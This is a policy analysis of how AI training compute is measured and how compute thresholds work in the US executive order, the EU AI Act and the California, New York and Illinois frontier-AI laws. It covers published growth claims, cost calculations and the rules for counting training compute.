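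In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief measured the company's compute in electrical power and reported that it grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts (Friar, 2026). Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so computing capacity grew faster than electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the same disclosures into H100-equivalents and gets a rise from 103,000 to 1.74 million, about 17-fold.

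Friar's larger point was that revenue directly tracks compute. OpenAI's annual revenue grew about tenfold over the same two years, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, roughly matching the growth in electrical power. But computing grew 17-fold, so revenue per unit of compute fell by about 40%, which weakens Friar's argument.

### Old and narrow figures

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a late-2025 Reason Foundation commentary on SB 53, states that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. It gives no source, but the figure matches Hernandez and Brown's 2020 result for image classifiers. Most estimates of the doubling time for language models are shorter.

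Reason Foundation used the figure to argue that a fixed threshold will miss capable models that take less compute to train, so legislators will have to keep updating the threshold. A better estimate of the rate strengthens this argument. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, developers need about four and a half years to match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP. At 3× a year they need just over two years, and at 10× a year they need one.

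Cost estimates also go out of date. Harned cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $70 million to $100 million. Harned notes that this fits the $100 million condition in SB 1047. At late-2026 rental prices, the same run costs roughly $120 million to $310 million.

The most consequential error of this kind is about how much compute is used to train current models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary published after the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, states that no current model meets the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Brookings cites no estimate of any model's training compute.

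The second half of that claim is wrong. By Meta's published figures, Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a model from July 2024 was already within a factor of three of the threshold. A model three orders of magnitude below the threshold would have used 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used in 2020.

The first half depends on outside estimates. Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if Epoch AI's figure were more than five times too high, and the low end of the estimated range for GPT-4.5 is also slightly above the threshold. Both estimates could be wrong, but the evidence weighs against a flat statement that no model qualifies.

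Singer and Phillips-Robins handled the same question better in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 16 October 2025. They reported that outside analysts estimated that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the threshold, and that other major labs would probably cross it soon. Readers could tell what kind of evidence this was and when it applied. The article uses "FLOPS" for a total, but it explains that the total covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a speed.

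This disagreement affects how widely one thinks the law applies. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that most of its requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. Brookings counts five to eight companies as currently covered. If no model had passed 10^26 FLOP, most of the law's requirements would have applied to none of them.

### Demand and capability

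Jensen Huang estimated at NVIDIA's conference in March 2026 that computing demand had risen a million times in two years, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He multiplied a 10,000-fold increase in the computation that AI work requires by a hundredfold increase in usage. NVIDIA's blog gave the period as "the last few years". In May, in a conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) transcribed, Huang spoke of a thousandfold difference multiplied by 100 times as many users, which makes 100,000.

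None of these figures is a count of chips. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists 4.6× growth in a year in the capacity to run AI agents, which would be about 21-fold over two years if that rate held. AMD's January chart shows the number of tokens models process rising a hundredfold in two years, which already includes the effects of both more users and longer answers. If demand had grown a millionfold while capacity grew 20-fold, suppliers that met all demand at the start would now meet one part in 50,000. Huang called the million "the feeling that we all have", and it is best treated as an impression.

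The other million is about progress. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware's *In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times* quoted Huang making the claim in its title, and also reported a claim that AI hardware had become a million times faster. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, about an earlier interview in Hong Kong, gives the likely arithmetic: demand for AI computing power grows 4× a year, and 4^10 is about 1.05 million.

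That figure is plausible for the growth of training compute but far too high for hardware speed. At the rates Pilz and colleagues measured from 2019 to early 2025, a single chip would become about 110 times as fast in ten years, and a leading supercomputer about 9,500 times as fast.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a scale on which capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a millionfold increase in compute adds about 2.3 points rather than making a model a million times as capable. Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67 on that scale. Better algorithms add to the gain, but there is no unit of capability in which AI is a million times better than in 2015.

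David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, calculated a millionfold increase differently. On the All-In podcast in 2025, he predicted that models, chips and data centres would each become 100 times more powerful in four years, and multiplied the three figures. The website All-In Predictions, which tracks such forecasts, interprets the data-centre figure as growth in the total computing capacity of AI data centres. But that total already includes the speed of the chips, so on this interpretation Sacks counted faster chips twice.

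Without the double counting, the forecast is a 10,000-fold increase in effective computing capacity, which isn't far-fetched. A hundredfold increase in four years is 3.2× a year, close to both recent growth in the world's stock of chips and a mid-range estimate of algorithmic progress. Individual chips have been getting faster by about 1.6× a year, or less than sevenfold in four years.

### Parameter counts

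In spring 2026 the market research firm Omdia published a report on trends in AI models. Cyprus Mail summarised its finding as a significant slowdown in the growth of frontier models. The evidence was their parameter counts, which grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year after that.

Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, and that is where developers have put most of the growth since 2021. Two models with published figures show how much this matters:

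| | GPT-3 (2020) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 405 billion | 2.3× |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 52× |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | about 120× |

Parameter counts changed very little in those four years. The rates in the Space War headline show the same pattern for the industry. If parameters grow 5% a year and datasets double every eight months, training compute still grows about 3× a year.

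Over the period in which Omdia found almost no growth in parameter counts, the largest known training run grew by a factor of hundreds. A legislator who read only the summary might wrongly conclude that training runs had stopped growing and that a FLOP threshold wouldn't need updating. Omdia may well be right about parameters, although its figures must rest partly on estimates or on open models because several leading developers don't disclose theirs. Its explanation for the slow growth, that AI agents now get much of their performance from using software tools, could also be right.

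### Four readings of one sentence

Bizcommunity printed a sentence very close to "AI compute doubles every six months." *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) states more clearly that the compute developers use to train cutting-edge AI systems has doubled every six months over the past decade. Without the mention of training, the claim could refer to any of the four quantities.

Suppose a regulator responsible for a 10^26 FLOP threshold reads the short version in December 2026, believes it, and plans for the next three years. Doubling every six months means growing 4× a year, or 64× by December 2029.

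| "AI compute" read as | What the regulator expects by the end of 2029 | What seems to follow for the threshold | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | The largest run grows from 5 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP | Raise it to keep it near the frontier | 5× a year since 2020, perhaps slower since mid-2025 |
| Installed compute | The world's chips could do 64 times as many 10^26 FLOP runs | Leave it, but expect more models and more use of each | 3× in 2025 |
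| Price-performance | A $140 million run costs $2.2 million | Add an exemption for small developers | 1.49× a year for chip purchases; rents rose in 2026 |
| Effective compute | The best model matches one trained today with 64 times the compute | Depends on how much of the growth is algorithmic | About 15× a year, if algorithms gain 3× |

If the sentence is about the largest training runs, the threshold goes from a fifth of the largest known run to less than a three-hundredth. A regulator who wants to cover only the frontier would have to raise the threshold 64-fold to keep it at a fifth.

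The world's chips could increase 64-fold without changing which kinds of training runs the threshold separates. Companies could use the extra chips to serve more users or to train many models of today's size. The regulator would need more staff to oversee the additional models, and might worry more about the electricity supply than about how to define a frontier model.

Price-performance affects who will be able to afford a training run above the threshold. If a run cost $2.2 million, university laboratories and start-ups could afford one, and rules written for a handful of very large companies would apply to them too. At the measured improvement rate of 1.49× a year, the cost would fall only to about $42 million, even if rental prices fell along with hardware prices, and most universities still could not afford it.

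Growth in effective compute can justify raising or lowering the threshold, depending on its source. If all of the 64-fold growth comes from larger runs, the regulator again has reason to raise the threshold. If it all comes from better algorithms, the largest run stays the same size, and by the end of 2029 a developer can match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep covering models of that capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold 64-fold.

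## What the laws count

The regulator in that example had to guess what "AI compute" meant. The legal thresholds leave less to guess because each text gives a unit, which for models is always the number of operations used in training. Two American texts, neither of them in force, also used other measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for the speed of computing clusters, and California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, included a condition on the cost of training.

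| Instrument | Number | Unit | What crossing it triggers | Second condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | none | revoked January 2025 |
| Same order, biological models | 10^23 | same | same | trained mainly on biological sequence data | revoked January 2025 |
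| Same order, clusters | 10^20 | operations per second | report of the cluster's existence, location and capacity | one site, links faster than 100 gigabits per second | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | floating-point operations | presumption of systemic risk, with testing, risk-reduction, incident and security duties | none, but the provider can contest it | in force |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 | floating-point operations | sign that a model is general-purpose, with documentation and copyright duties | can generate text, speech, images or video | published 2025, not binding |
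| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | integer or floating-point operations | safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit | training cost above $100 million | vetoed 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | same | short transparency report, incident reports | revenue above $500 million adds a safety framework and risk summaries | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | same | transparency report, incident reports | revenue above $500 million adds published safety protocols | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
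| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | same | transparency report, incident reports | revenue above $500 million adds a safety framework and yearly audit | takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |

### What developers above the line have to do

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report their training plans, the security of the training process and of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. A training run of that size costs about $140,000 at $2 per H100-hour, so this threshold could apply to university laboratories and start-ups.

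President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national security oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Passing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. In deciding, it can consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

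The Commission uses its lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The small model in the guidelines' annex, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, falls just below it. The American threshold for biological models is also 10^23, but the two are unrelated.

California's SB 53 has two tiers of duties, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Every developer above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from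 a single incident. A new company that spent $140 million of its investors' money on a 10^26 FLOP run, and had no sales yet, would have to publish the short report and report incidents, but would not have to publish a framework.

New York and Illinois use the same two numbers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that rewrote it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

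The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the act in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

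A developer can come under these rules before it has performed 10^26 operations. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used "or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed that threshold. Without the words about intent, a company could run a large cluster for weeks before any duty applied.

### Operations without any adjustment

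The American texts all give the threshold as a total, a "quantity of computing power" greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. But "computing power" usually means speed, so the phrase makes it easy to confuse totals with rates, a mistake that appears in many published claims. The Assembly committee made it too, describing SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion H100s, several thousand times the number of H100-equivalents in the world.

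That total is nominal: every operation counts the same, whatever it achieves. If two models each used 2 × 10^26 operations, one trained with the methods of 2020 and the other with those of 2026, all three state laws count them as the same size. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, the newer model has 729 times the effective compute. A model trained in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations would be far more capable than the 2020 model, yet it would fall below the laws' threshold.

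None of the thresholds adjusts for number format either, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. But the format affects how soon a developer reaches a threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the cluster of 100,000 chips from the first worked example would pass California's threshold on the fifteenth day instead of the twenty-ninth.

American lawmakers included integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU's definition covers only floating-point operations. Training done in integer arithmetic would therefore count in California but, on a literal reading, not in the EU. The difference hardly matters for now, because developers train large models almost entirely with floating-point numbers.

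### The order's line for computing clusters

The order's 10^20 threshold covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster of machines at one site, whether or not they were training a model on it. Of the four quantities called compute, this comes closest to installed compute, though at a single site rather than across a company or the world.

A developer can be over a model threshold but under a cluster threshold, or the reverse. A developer with 50,000 H100s would be at half the cluster threshold, counting at 16 bits, but could still pass the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilisation. A company that used 200,000 H100s only to answer customers' questions would be over the cluster threshold without training anything. The order combined both tests for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions,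 the cloud companies were to report a foreign customer's training run if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above 10^20 operations per second.

Number format matters more when a law counts operations per second than when it counts total operations. The order referred to a cluster's "theoretical maximum computing capacity" without specifying a format. Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre of August 2024 at 80,000 H100-equivalents. If those were all H100s in one network, their peak speed was about 8 × 10^19 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just under the order's threshold, and 1.6 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, well over it. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the higher figure, but a company could have disputed that reading.

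The largest site of November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would be about 15 times over the threshold even at 16-bit precision. A threshold that only the very largest sites exceeded in 2024 would now cover many more, and the order left the Commerce Department to update it.

California's SB 1047 contained almost the same definition of a cluster and would have required cluster operators to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers. Neither law counts computing speed.

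### SB 1047's dollar condition

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the definition. Developers would have had to reasonably assess the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2026, the state would have raised the $100 million threshold each year in line with consumer prices.

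The dollar condition made the bill's reach depend on how much computation a dollar buys. At 69 million H100-hours, a 10^26 FLOP run costs $100 million when the rent is $1.44 an hour. Above that rent, the dollar condition makes no difference, because any run with enough operations also costs enough. Below it, cost determines whether the bill covers a run. At $1.00 an hour, a developer could use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million.

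| Rent per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.30 | $90 million | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |

Since a model had to meet both conditions, cheaper computing could raise the threshold but never lower it below 10^26. If rents had fallen from $1.44 as fast as chip price-performance has been improving (1.49× a year), the threshold would have reached about 3.3 × 10^26 after three years, before adjusting for inflation. At 5× a year, the largest training runs would have grown 125-fold over the same time, so the dollar condition would have raised the threshold much too slowly to keep it near the frontier.

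The $100 million threshold also made number format matter indirectly. Because 8-bit training halves the cost of a run, the same number of operations at $2 an hour could cost more or less than $100 million, depending on the format.

For fine-tuned versions of a covered model, the bill set lower thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The dollar condition would hardly ever have mattered for these models, because that much computation would cost less than $10 million only if the price of an H100 fell below 48 cents an hour.

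The maximum fine would also have depended on market prices. For a first offence, it would have been 10% of the cost of the compute the developer had used for training, so the maximum for the same run would have fallen as chips got cheaper.

New York's original RAISE Act had a cost condition too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it applied to models above 10^26 operations with compute costs above $100 million, and that the final version follows California's definition instead. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley, also describe the final thresholds as the same as California's. Both states therefore replaced the compute-cost condition with one based on the developer's revenue. Revenue is also in dollars, but it measures the developer's size and does not change directly with chip prices.

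### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for 10^26. It was an interim figure, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce had defined the technical conditions for reporting. The largest well-known model at the time was GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The threshold was five times higher, so it probably covered nothing then on the market. The most natural reading of the date and these numbers is that officials wanted to hear about the next generation of models.

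The later American figures seem to come from this one. SB 1047 was introduced in California in February 2024, about three months after the order. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and its definition of a cluster repeated the order's 10^20 figure and its networking speed of 100 gigabits per second. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by experts Governor Newsom had convened. New York then adopted California's definition, and Illinois uses it almost word for word.

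The documents suggest that the three states kept 10^26 because it was a convenient interim federal figure, rather than each judging separately that danger begins there. Copying the figure is reasonable because developers can then follow one definition across the country, but the states' agreement adds little evidence that the number is right.

The EU's reasons are a little better documented. The AI Act's recitals describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, and 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold to adjust over time. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the Commission explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU therefore set its threshold just below the best existing models, while the White House set its own just above them, which accounts for most of the tenfold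 gap. Neither explanation ties the number to a particular dangerous ability that appears at that scale.

The Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP corresponds roughly to the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Act's recitals treat a billion parameters as a sign of generality. By the usual formula, a model of exactly that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

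The experts Newsom convened were wary of relying on any single number. In a passage the committee quotes, they point to the EU's Annex XIII and its scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to risky models below the compute threshold. They recommend that lawmakers be able to change both the metric and the threshold's value. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law make 10^26 FLOP part of the definition of a frontier model, so regulators can't designate a model trained with less compute, and developers have no presumption to rebut.

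### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, even though better algorithms play no part in the FLOP count.

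By autumn 2026, the Commission had not used this power to change the figure, and legislators had not changed it either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July, but *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide from October, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25 and the California and New York thresholds as 10^26. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it is in the Commission's own guidelines, not in the Act.

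American lawmakers have moved away from letting officials set the compute threshold. The 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 1047, the bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new board. If the agency did nothing, the original thresholds would have stayed in place. The agency could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million cost threshold.

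An earlier version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to California's attorney general, but legislators removed it in response to objections. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature passes another bill.

The statute sets out what the department must weigh, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*:

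- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

A FLOP total can give early warning because a developer has to plan the size of a run before starting it. However, outsiders have difficulty verifying the total. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 could be off by a factor of 31, and a state official with the same public information could not do better. A threshold in effective compute would be worse by nearly every criterion, since even the developer would first have to choose a base year, a benchmark and a slope. On alignment with other laws, the 2023 order's definition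 is no longer in force, and the most prominent foreign threshold is a tenth of California's.

The criteria leave open whether the threshold should rise or fall. The department has to recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which means raising the threshold if the largest training runs keep growing. But the Assembly committee's analysis mentions that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, which is a reason to lower it.

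The committee also cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as those in 2023. Starting from GPT-4's level, that would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 20 times the threshold.

According to a finding in the bill, which AGORA reproduces, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might then require additional legislation. This suggests that legislators meant the yearly review mainly for keeping up with the largest models. The committee took a broader view and thought the department could recommend definitions based on what models can do.

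Illinois has a looser review requirement. From 2029, its emergency management agency must send the legislature a yearly report that includes recommended updates to the law, "if any", but the law lists no criteria for the compute figure. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, New York's amended act has a section on rulemaking authority, but its 10^26 threshold is in the statutory definition, as in the other two states.

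California's review will come first. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026 and must send its first report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. In August, the page that tracks the report, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the deadline but no filing. The report is separate from the Government Operations Agency's November recommendations on safety standards and emergency shutdowns, which appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

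## Which computation is added to a model's total

Whether a model passes 10^26 FLOP depends on which computation its developer must count. The choice made little difference when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, for having one model write training text for another, and for distillation. Erben and colleagues report that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

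### Four sets of accounting rules

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the most detailed official rules. As a general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions listed in the annex. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers this in one sentence. The total includes the first training run, plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer later applies to an existing model.

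The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, made its own recommendations in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. Erben and colleagues proposed a test under which computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

| Computation | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
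| Pretraining | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | implied | yes |
| Reinforcement learning: parameter updates | yes | yes | implied | yes |
| Reinforcement learning: text the model writes while practising | yes, on a natural reading | probably | not addressed | yes |
| Synthetic data written in advance | yes, unless public | not mentioned | not addressed | no |
| Training a teacher model | no | not mentioned | not addressed | no |
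| Failed and experimental runs | no | not mentioned | no | no |
| Merged or expanded models | sum of the parts | unclear | sum, if trained together | depends on the method |
| Inference after release | no | no | not addressed | no |

The Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct totals. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which marks a model as general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider uses the wider, "cumulative" count.

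The Commission and the Forum both ignore number format and leave out recomputation, in which a chip repeats a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. Recomputation raises the number of operations a chip performs without improving the model, so a developer who estimates the total from chip-hours has to subtract it.

### Practice answers and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning takes computation both to generate practice answers and to train on them. By the usual rule, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation makes up a quarter of the stage's computation. That share rises to 57% (8 of every 14 operations) if the model generates four tokens for every one it trains on.

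The share can be far higher. The Go system AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from that move, according to Erben and colleagues. Choosing moves therefore took about 540 times as much computation as learning from them.

Practice games count under the test Erben and colleagues propose, because the games depend on the model's current skill and would be of little use for training another model. SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to cover the practice answers too. The Commission's annex doesn't name reinforcement learning, but it always counts parameter updates and also counts the generation of private training data. The Forum doesn't address the question.

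Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data before training is more contentious. The European Commission includes it, even for samples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, the exemption lets a developer lower a model's total by publishing the synthetic dataset.

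Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate such synthetic data. They compare the data to a human-written dataset, which a developer can store and reuse for other models, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They also doubt that anyone could trace the compute. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

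Some of the disputed items barely change the total. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, training on preferences between pairs of answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. That training still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks about one. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and the Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

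### Teachers and students

A distilled model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so its capabilities depend partly on the computation used to train the teacher. The Commission explicitly excludes that computation from the distilled model's total, but includes the computation used to generate the teacher's answers if they are private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues likewise count the computation a teacher uses to label examples during the student's training, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

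Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the rules differently, counting the original model's compute towards any distilled or quantised version. This makes sense for quantisation, which stores the same parameters with fewer digits, but for distillation it conflicts with the annex. The confusion may come from another part of the guidelines, where the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pretraining starts as work on the same model, and lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. The annex is more specific about what to count, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

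New York's RAISE Act originally defined frontier models to include any model distilled from one at a compute cost above $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have covered distilled models trained with less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the main threshold. The 2026 amendment deleted this clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

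California never had such a clause. In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a student that falls below the threshold. Curl suggests that the state may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's total.

The bypass would only partly work for a company that trains its own teacher. Training a teacher with more than 10^26 operations makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. If its revenue is above $500 million, it also needs a safety framework and has to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report and would be encouraged, but not required,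 to report incidents involving it. A company that distils someone else's model has more to gain, because SB 53 places no duties on it if it has trained nothing above the threshold itself, however capable the student is.

### Failed runs and merged models

The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all leave out experiments that contributed nothing to a model except what the developer's staff learned from them. This is by far the largest exclusion. Final training runs seem to have used less than a third of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024, so counting the rest would more than triple the company's total. Nobody could say how to divide the experiments' compute among its models.

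The exclusion also means, oddly, that the Commission's rules count all the computation used to generate synthetic data if the developer keeps one sample in a hundred, but none of it if the attempt fails and the developer discards all the data.

Merging raises the opposite problem, counting the same work more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes three copies, trains each copy on a different subject with another 2 × 10^25, and averages the parameters. Each copy has a total of 8 × 10^25, and adding the three totals gives 2.4 × 10^26, but this counts the base model's training three times. Erben and colleagues would count it once and add the further training of the three copies, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission's rule, which includes the compute used to train the combined parameters, allows the same calculation.

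The rules give different totals when a developer combines several finished models into a larger one. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one model that uses only some of its parts for each token. The Commission's rule gives 10^26 FLOP. The Forum's rule gives the same total if the developer then trains the parts together, and otherwise treats them as ten separate models. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they think combining models mostly pools abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide computation by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

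### One model under each set of rules

A model's total can vary greatly depending on which computation is counted. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a base model and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Before training, a teacher model uses 1 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for it. Training the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Sum, in units of 10^25 FLOP | Total | Side of 10^26 |
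|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8 | 8 × 10^25 | below |
| Frontier Model Forum, without practice answers | 8 + 1.3 | 9.3 × 10^25 | below |
| Frontier Model Forum, with practice answers | 8 + 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | above |
| Erben and colleagues | 8 + 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | above |
| SB 53, counting only what it lists | 8 + 3 | 1.1 × 10^26 | above |
| European Commission | 8 + 3 + 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | above |
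| SB 53 with the teacher added, as Curl suggests | 8 + 3 + 20 | 3.1 × 10^26 | above |

The "pretraining only" row shows the figure an outsider would probably publish. An official who relied on that figure would conclude that SB 53 doesn't cover the model, but the developer's own count under the law would put the model over the threshold.

The second row assumes that the model writes four tokens for every one it trains on, so only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of the reinforcement learning goes into updates. The total falls below 10^26 FLOP if the model writes more than 1.5 tokens for every one it trains on. For a developer this close to the threshold, how practice answers are counted matters more than how synthetic data is counted, and the Forum's recommendations don't settle how to count the answers.

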